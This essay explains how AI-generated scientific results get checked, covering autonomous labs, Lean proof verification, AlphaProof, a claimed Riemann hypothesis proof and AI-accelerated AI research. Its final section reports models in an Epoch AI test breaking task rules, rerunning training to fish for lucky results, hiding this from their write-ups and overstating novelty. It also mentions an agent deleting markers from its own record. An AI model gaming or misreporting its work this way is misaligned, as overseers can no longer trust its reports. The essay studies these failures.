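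The second problem in the table can cause a failed prediction to be counted as a success. An ordered crystal of another target, Mg₃NiO₄, would produce a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no peak there. The team fitted a disordered structure instead and still counted the target as made. If the only response to a missing peak is to fit a different structure, the scan can't count against the predicted ordering.

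The sample seems to have had the intended composition, but there was no sign of the predicted arrangement of atoms. Mixed oxides of magnesium and nickel are well studied, and the distance over which their structure repeats shrinks steadily as the share of nickel rises, from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's value was 4.203, so nickel made up about 26% of its metal atoms, compared with 25% in the target.

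In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, responded to early criticism with additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication. But she noted that many of the A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns, and that the software had treated them as new compounds because their compositions differed.

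In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes. They then reanalyzed the scans by hand, and reviewers checked the results. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. This lowered the official success rate from 41 of 58 targets (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%). The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now refers to "inorganic materials".

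The correction and the critique are more compatible than they seem. Under the corrected paper's criteria, a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, so a confirmed success can still be a material that chemists already knew. The reanalysis also included a search for known compounds that could explain each pattern, as Leeman and colleagues had recommended. But it used the same X-ray data, so it couldn't settle questions that those data leave open. There is fairly good evidence that the A-Lab can make a requested composition, but only weak evidence that it discovered anything.

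Another laboratory has since made one of the targets, Ba₆Ta₂Na₂V₂O₁₇, according to a 2024 paper cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). This supports the prediction that the compound can exist, but it can't show what was in the A-Lab's sample. The same article cites a similar problem with MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures. Researchers made a disordered form of one compound it predicted, but that form was first described in 1971 and was already in MatterGen's training data.

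### What a second kind of measurement adds

Bayes' rule shows how little a matching pattern can reveal. Suppose a chemist initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a sample is ordered and an 80% chance that it is disordered. An ordered sample would give a matching pattern 90% of the time and a disordered one 88% of the time. A match multiplies the odds that the sample is ordered by

0.90 / 0.88 = 1.02

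The probability of ordering rises from 20% to 20.4%. A longer scan would help only if it revealed a difference between the two patterns that the first scan missed.

Suppose a second kind of measurement detects a sign of ordering in 90% of ordered samples and 5% of disordered ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that the sample is ordered by 18, raising the probability to 82%, and a negative result lowers it to 2.6%. The second measurement is more informative only because it rarely gives a positive result for a disordered sample.

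The right measurement depends on how the explanations differ. Chemical analysis can't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one that contains the same elements in the same amounts. Scientists could instead tune the X-rays to an energy that one of the elements absorbs strongly, which makes that element scatter them differently from the other.

Chemical analysis is more useful when the candidates have different compositions. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from Ceder's group that now helps interpret the A-Lab's scans. The program searches for every combination of known compounds that fits a pattern well, instead of settling on one. For one sample, it found four explanations that fitted almost equally well, with errors between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main ingredients, but the third ingredient could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide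 or silicate, an oxide of aluminum and cobalt, or an oxide of sodium and cobalt. An electron microscope that identifies the elements in individual grains might show which explanation is right. Measuring the average composition of the whole powder would be much less useful, because the main ingredients contain most of the same elements.

Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known ingredients. It identified all 20 from eight-minute scans, compared with 18 for Jade, a widely used commercial program. On 20 products of real reactions, Dara's best answer accounted for every peak in 15 cases, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for Jade. The expert could see Dara's suggestions, so the comparison isn't fully independent, and accounting for every peak doesn't prove that the identification is right. Dara can't identify compounds that are missing from its database, and it often gives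 chemically implausible answers, such as pure lithium or sodium metal in a sample that has been exposed to air.

A second measurement can also test whether the first one measured the right thing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a robotic search for battery liquids that conduct electricity well. The researchers then tested the liquids in battery cells, because good conductivity doesn't guarantee a good battery. The review recommends that future materials laboratories use independent kinds of measurement and report attempted, claimed and confirmed compounds separately.

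### Choosing an experiment on which explanations disagree

Retained data can't distinguish between two mechanisms that would produce the same observations. Zenil and colleagues point out that finding the real cause in such cases may require an intervention, which means deliberately changing something to see what happens. The active loop in the hidden-rule experiment could choose which part of a fixed sequence to look at, but a laboratory can create a situation that would not otherwise have occurred.

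Suppose a recipe produces very little of its target. The reaction may be slow, or the target may be unstable under those conditions. Both explanations predict a low yield, so more records of the same failure would not help tell them apart. Regrinding the powder and heating it longer at a higher temperature would probably raise the yield if the reaction was merely slow. If the chance of a rise is 70% when the reaction is slow and 10% when the target is unstable, seeing a rise multiplies the odds in favor of a slow reaction by 7.

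Szymanski and colleagues did much the same. They blamed slow reactions for 11 of the 17 failures, then reground some of the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures. Two more targets formed, including Mg₃NiO₄. The extra heating was meant to distinguish between two explanations. It showed that the ingredients could combine, but neither explanation concerned whether the atoms would be ordered.

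The A-Lab's software also chose experiments that could show why a recipe had failed. The finished sample showed which unwanted compounds remained but not how they had formed, so the software tried the same ingredients at a temperature 300°C lower, to catch the intermediate compounds before they reacted further. It then raised the temperature in steps of 100°C. If two sets of ingredients formed the same intermediates, the software didn't need to test both at higher temperatures, which reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80% for some targets.

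These experiments tested explanations of why a recipe had failed. The A-Lab had no comparable procedure for challenging a reported success. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should try to show that the sample is really a known one. Wason's participants made a similar mistake by testing only number triples they expected to fit their rule.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2025 and 2026

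Newer laboratories have combined software-designed experiments with human checks and additional measurements. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected a language model and logical reasoning software to Eve, a robot scientist (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and combined the patterns it found with laboratory measurements (The Brighter Side of News, *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*). This produced 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids.

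The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids. Robots added these amino acids to yeast under different kinds of chemical stress, measured its growth, and analyzed its chemistry by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Among other effects, the experiments showed that a related substance, aminoadipate, partly protected yeast from formic acid. An experiment that adds a substance gives better evidence of an effect than a correlation in stored data, because the experimenters control what changes. People still set the limits of the research and did some of the physical work.

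Google and the company Molecule.one used Gemini 4 Argon and an automated laboratory to look for a new chemical reaction in October 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* ("AI brings 'alien science' closer") reports that the goal was to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common fragments useful in drugs. The AI proposed a reaction within three days and later planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists checked and corrected the plan, but most experiments failed because two starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen.

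One experiment without the problematic ingredient worked. The chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient in the next round, and 37 of 96 attempts produced the desired compound. By November 1 the researchers had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. The first round corrected a mistake that the people and the AI had shared, so either of them would probably have missed it again if they had reviewed the plan.

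Results are easier to interpret when an instrument can directly measure the property being improved. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* ("When the laboratory chooses its next experiment"). It measured each sample's optical properties and used the results to adjust the next recipe. It could improve brightness without information about exactly how the atoms were arranged, although a badly calibrated sensor could still produce misleading measurements.

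None of these results is an independent replication, because the teams that ran the systems also confirmed the findings. A contaminated ingredient or a faulty instrument could affect every repetition in one laboratory, just as a mismarked dipstick would spoil all of Roxanne's comparisons. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each usually answers only part of the question.

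## Proofs checked by computer

A mathematical proof that includes every step leaves less room for misinterpretation than a laboratory measurement, because each step either follows the rules of logic or doesn't. But mathematicians usually leave out steps that an expert can fill in, and rely on other experts to notice mistakes. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the tightest possible. After studying it for four years, twelve referees were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* ("If the question is how we can know that a mathematical solution is"). Hales then started a project to check the whole proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

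Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, and its original purpose was to show that software had no bugs. De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* ("A Brazilian behind the scenes of a revolution in mathematics") that showing this cost ten times as much as writing the software. Mathematicians later adopted Lean and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

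### What the kernel does

Lean has two layers, as Xataka explains. The larger one, the elaborator, lets a person or an AI write proofs with shortcuts, then translates those proofs into a long series of very simple steps. The smaller one, the kernel, checks those steps one at a time.

Suppose a proof has established that a number n is divisible by 4, and that every number divisible by 4 is even. The kernel accepts the conclusion that n is even. If the proof had established only that n is even, the kernel would reject the conclusion that n is divisible by 4, even if n happened to be 8. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident they were, or whether the conclusion is true. A rejection therefore shows only that this argument fails to prove the theorem, not that the theorem is false.

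Lean accepts a file containing an unfinished proof, with a warning, if the word "sorry" stands in for the missing argument. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, begins with a proof that 2 = 2 consisting only of "sorry". If a user checks what the theorem depends on, Lean lists the placeholder as an unproved assumption.

A language model that has learned something false about numbers will tend to repeat the error when it reviews its own work, but the kernel does not share the error because it has learned nothing about numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the worry that one computer is checking another's work by pointing out that a language model is statistical, while a proof checker applies fixed rules literally.

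### Errors in published proofs

Formalizing a proof, which means translating it into a language like Lean, can reveal mistakes that experts missed. In 2023, the mathematician Terence Tao found a small mistake in one of his own papers while formalizing it in Lean. A much larger gap remained for about two decades in the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 pages. The theorem lists every finite simple group. A group describes a set of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers.

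In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the part about one family, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied that part in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. Experts who had relied on the theorem before then were right about the result but didn't have a complete proof. If the proof had been written in Lean, the software would have listed the missing part as an unproved assumption.

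Formal proofs are much longer than human ones. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with about 13 million lines, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Andrew Wiles's published proof had 129 pages, so the formal proof has about 100,000 lines for each of his pages. This comparison overstates how much length formalization adds, because Wiles could cite earlier results that the formal version had to prove. Still, the difference in length explains why few people formalized large proofs by hand.

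### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained itself using the results of Lean's proof checks. Its best-known result is from July 2024, but the timeline on Lean's website dates the *Nature* paper about the system to November 2025.

AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. DeepMind started with about a million problems in ordinary language, and a language model translated them into Lean in many different ways, producing about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but a wrong translation could still be useful because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, and the translation leaves out the word "odd". The new statement is false, because 2² leaves a remainder of 4, and AlphaProof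 could learn from disproving it.

At any point in a proof, Lean can display the facts established so far and the goals that remain. AlphaProof's neural network read this display and suggested tactics, which are instructions such as "consider two cases" or "use induction". It also estimated how many more tactics the proof would need. To prove that n² + n is always even, for instance, it might suggest treating even and odd n separately. Lean would carry this out and return two new goals:

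- If n = 2k, show that 4k² + 2k is even.
- If n = 2k + 1, show that (2k + 1)(2k + 2) is even.

Both follow after a little algebra, since each expression has a factor of 2. If a suggested tactic didn't apply, Lean returned an error and the search dropped that branch. The search otherwise resembled the one game programs use, putting more effort into promising branches. In a proof by cases, however, AlphaProof concentrated on the case that looked hardest, because such a proof is worthless until every case is proved.

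The network first trained on ordinary code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. After that, it learned mainly from the proofs and disproofs that its own searches completed. It trained on each one to suggest the tactics that had worked and to predict how many steps had remained at each point. Better suggestions shortened the searches, so the system could solve harder problems, and the proofs of those problems became new training data.

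AlphaProof wrote all of these proofs, just as the model that rewarded itself for agreement wrote all of its own solutions. But AlphaProof received a reward only when Lean verified its proof, so a network that gave the same answer to every problem would have received very little reward.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations of each problem, such as special cases and simpler versions. DeepMind called this test-time reinforcement learning. Unlike the majority-vote method of the same name, which rewarded answers that matched the most common one, it required AlphaProof to prove each variation.

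At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. The result was remarkable in 2024, but the formal proofs of 2026 are far more advanced.

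Experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. During training, a mistranslation only produced a different exercise, but in the competition, even a valid proof of a mistranslated problem would not have solved the original.

### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

In Lean, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another must also give a natural number. Lean therefore defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the ordinary answer, −1, isn't a natural number. This convention causes no problems for people who remember it.

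Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than they have. Someone writes the requirement as

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

and declares both amounts to be natural numbers. Lean accepts a one-line proof, because every natural number is at least 0. The theorem is true, but it says nothing about the software. A program that pays out $3 from an account containing $2, and then records a balance of 0, satisfies it perfectly. The bank meant

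withdrawal ≤ balance

which is false when the withdrawal is 3 and the balance is 2. Making the amounts integers would also have worked, because Lean's answer to 2 − 3 is then −1.

No improvement to the kernel would catch this, because the proof contains no mistake. A theorem can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other. If they require a number to be both even and odd, for example, any conclusion follows from them. A self-improving system rewarded for proving theorems it had stated itself could earn rewards this way with very little effort, even without looking for loopholes.

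People can test a formal statement much as they test a program. They can try particular numbers, and a balance of $2 with a withdrawal of $3 would have exposed the bank's mistake at once. They can also try to prove something that should follow from the statement. The bank's theorem should have implied that a customer with $2 can't withdraw $3, but nobody could have derived that from it.

In software, the program that was proved correct may also differ from the one that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers proved the central properties of the protocol in Lean, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A slow verifier written in Lean agreed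 with the fast one on every test, which is good evidence but doesn't cover untested cases. Someone still has to check the Lean statements against the paper.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

These questions all arose together on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the primes are spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, while a formula by Gauss predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The hypothesis limits how large such errors can become.

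Alpöge published only Lean code, with no written argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude and verified in Lean") gives the code's length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had happened to post four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the formal statement, and does it rely on a bug in Lean?

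The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favor. The mathematicians Sutherland (2026) and Rubinstein (2026) also published detailed records of their own checks, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* respectively.

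| What could have been wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code might be incomplete or broken | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| The proof might assume what it should prove | List every axiom it depends on | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Someone might have altered Mathlib's definitions | Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| The proof might be of some other theorem | Compare its statement with Mathlib's, using two separate tools | Same statement |
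| The kernel might have a bug | Run separately written kernels on the whole proof | All accepted it |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathematicians routinely use the three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third lets it treat related objects as one object. If Alpöge's code had added a fourth axiom asserting the Riemann hypothesis, the kernel would have accepted a one-line proof, but the axiom would have appeared in this list.

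#### Does the statement say what mathematicians mean?

The formal statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have bent it to suit the argument. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which for large enough values of s equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers. In words, it reads:

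For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where ζ is known to be zero. Without it the statement would be false, since −2 does not have a real part of 1/2. The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

The third condition excludes s = 1 because of a convention like the one for subtraction. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum becomes infinite, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a false counterexample without this condition. The assigned value is about −0.98, so the condition is unnecessary but harmless.

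According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested the definition indirectly, by using the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the definition had been subtly wrong, one of these derivations would probably have failed. Like a second kind of measurement in a laboratory, this test could give a different result from rereading the definition.

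#### How far can anyone trust the kernel?

Kernels do have bugs. Mereja mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Such a bug would be especially dangerous in training, because a system that makes millions of attempts and is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts one could learn to trigger it. One useful way to detect such bugs would be to look for statements that the system can both prove and disprove.

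Several people have therefore written kernels independently, in different programming languages. If each of three kernels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their bugs are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw in the logic that all three apply, adding a hundred more kernels that apply the same logic wouldn't bring the total risk below one in a million.

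Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address the shared risk. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Sutherland found that older versions of both gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in Alpöge's code. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

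The checkers also worked from an exported file that contained only the proof's basic steps. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might interfere with the check, but not if the checker never runs it. The coding agent that deleted the markers from its own record succeeded because nobody had separated its code from the checker in this way.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the AI that helped find the proof also helped test it. This would be a serious weakness if Claude's reports were the only evidence. But Claude only started the checking programs, whose results don't depend on its judgment. Both mathematicians published their logs and what others need to repeat the checks, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got exactly the same exported file.

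#### A shorter proof that people still don't understand

On November 25 a version with about 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked this one too, and it passed. Lean had accepted the long version because unnecessary steps, even millions of them, don't make a proof invalid.

Neither version explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, which is 265 pages long, deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves in full. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof.

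Alessandro Masullo's human-written proof was released on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft, unlike Alpöge's proof, was meant for people to read, but mathematicians have far better reason to believe Alpöge's.

### Which statement is worth proving?

The kernel can't tell an important theorem from a trivial one. A recent result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why this matters even when nobody has made a mistake. The equations are

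∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

together with the condition that the fluid doesn't compress. Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, and f any outside force acting on it. A famous question asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, with speeds that become infinite in a finite time.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid can break down if a suitable smooth force f acts on it. The official rules of the million-dollar prize for this problem allow such a force in a proof of breakdown. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians have still debated whether the result answers the original question, though nobody in its article disputes the logic. The claim that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it is more surprising.

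That claim is also stronger, because zero force (f = 0) counts as a smooth force. Anyone who proves breakdown without a force also proves that it can happen under some smooth force, but the reverse doesn't follow. A proof checker can confirm a valid proof of either claim, and even the implication between them. It can't determine whether a proof that uses a force settles the question people cared about. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* made this point when the Riemann proof came out, noting that Lean confirms the claim at the top of a file but can't confirm that it is the famous problem.

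Reading the statements of computer-checked proofs is becoming a practical difficulty. Torres cites a report in *Quanta* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt each. Even if Lean checked them all, somebody would have to read 377 statements to learn what they mean and which ones matter. Zenil and colleagues argue that validation becomes more important when proposals are easy to generate, because deciding which to keep becomes the bottleneck. In mathematics, AI has made proofs easy to produce too, and much of the remaining work is reading the statements. Chen and colleagues similarly separate verifying an answer from the earlier problem of choosing what deserves evaluation, and their scale from weak to strong evaluators covers only verification.

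### A machine that proves each change will help

In 2003, long before any of this was practical, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that would use proofs to improve itself. It has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, known facts about its surroundings, and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes.

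The search looks for a proof that

expected utility of switching to a new program now > expected utility of keeping the old program and continuing to search

When it finds one, the machine switches. The right-hand side includes the value of any better change the search might find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting would be worthwhile. It can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including its proof search.

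A Gödel machine would write its own proposals, but it wouldn't need to test them on sample questions, because a proof covers every case that the axioms describe. For example, a proof could show that a new sorting program always gives the same result as the old one in fewer steps, whereas a coding agent that passes 200 tests may still fail the next one.

However, few useful changes have proofs like that. Suppose the machine is considering a new training method that might make it better at predicting the weather. To prove that the method would help, it would need axioms about the weather and about how neural networks learn that were detailed enough to settle the question in advance, and nobody has such axioms. That is why the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on tests instead. A valid proof can also reach a false conclusion if its axioms are false. For example, if they state that the machine's memory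 never fails, the machine may prove that it should delete its backups.

### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine would also run into a limit on what any system can prove about its own proofs. Suppose it could hand control to a successor that uses the same axioms and acts on anything it proves. To approve the handover without knowing which theorems the successor will prove, the machine would try to prove that every statement provable from those axioms is true.

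Write □P for "the system can prove P". The principle is then

□P → P

for every statement P. This sounds harmless, and anyone who uses the system presumably believes it. But in 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that if a system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove □P → P for some statement P, it can already prove P itself. The theorem covers Lean's logic, along with nearly every other system that mathematicians use.

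The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel had shown how to construct. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if the system can prove L, then P". Assume the system can prove □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then prove "if the system can prove L, then P", because that is what L says.
2. It can also prove that it can prove L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task.
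3. Combining these, it can prove P. So □L → □P.
4. By the assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
5. But this is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
6. It can therefore prove □L, and by step 4 it can prove P.

The argument doesn't require P to be true. If P is "0 = 1", then a system that can prove "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" can prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

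The Gödel machine therefore can't prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. Let P be "the new controller will never overheat the reactor". If the machine can already prove P, it doesn't need the principle. Otherwise, proving □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) would let it conclude that the controller is safe without any information about the controller. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

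The obstacle arises only when the system replaces the kernel or stops consulting it. Otherwise, the successor could submit each of its proofs to the original kernel, which can check them without proving that it is itself trustworthy. AlphaProof could have gone on improving in this way indefinitely. A system that no longer relies on the original kernel could approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, if it can prove that those are sound, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

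The other option is to bring in stronger assumptions from outside. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron do this by relying on set theory to show that the checkers are sound. If set theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency either, so a doubter could keep asking for stronger assumptions without end. Mathematicians stop at set theory partly because its axioms seem true to them and partly because a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction. That record is good evidence that set theory is consistent, but it isn't a proof. Gottlob Frege's earlier foundation didn't last as long. In 1902, when the second volume of his work on logic was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that one of its axioms led to a contradiction.

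## AI systems that do AI research and evaluate their successors

An AI company has to train and test a language model to find out whether a new training method produces a better one, because a proof checker can't determine this. AI now does much of that work. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results, in an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

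Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that developers also increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code. One family of models can then produce the proposals, the test questions and some of the verdicts.

### How much faster is the research?

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. Faster growth in computing power did not cause this acceleration. People still led the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

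Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with great uncertainty. METR's progress index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures could both be right. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work and has no effect on the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish. The total time falls to

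0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54

of what it was, so the company moves only 1.85 times as fast. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

Counting code avoids this problem but creates others. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each of Anthropic's researchers could achieve. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Claude, whose own usefulness was being estimated, checked the mathematics, and no second person did.

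In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much about the risk.

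Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

The public can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although it uses the free access they provide.

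Other companies mostly assess their own models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. FutureSearch reports that, according to Google's model card, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

### Two tests of whole research projects

AI systems can help researchers more easily than they can replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method on its own. The standard was SDPO, a method that human researchers had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and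 a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from breaking the task's rules. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gain achieved within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The method that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 developed did not improve performance.

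The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which can look good by luck alone. Their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both models also described their methods as newer than they were.

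Epoch discovered this because it had the full records of the work and a human result for comparison. A reviewer who had only the write-ups could easily have approved both methods, which might then have been used to train a later model.

Newer models already knew about SDPO but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match SDPO even when given the original paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

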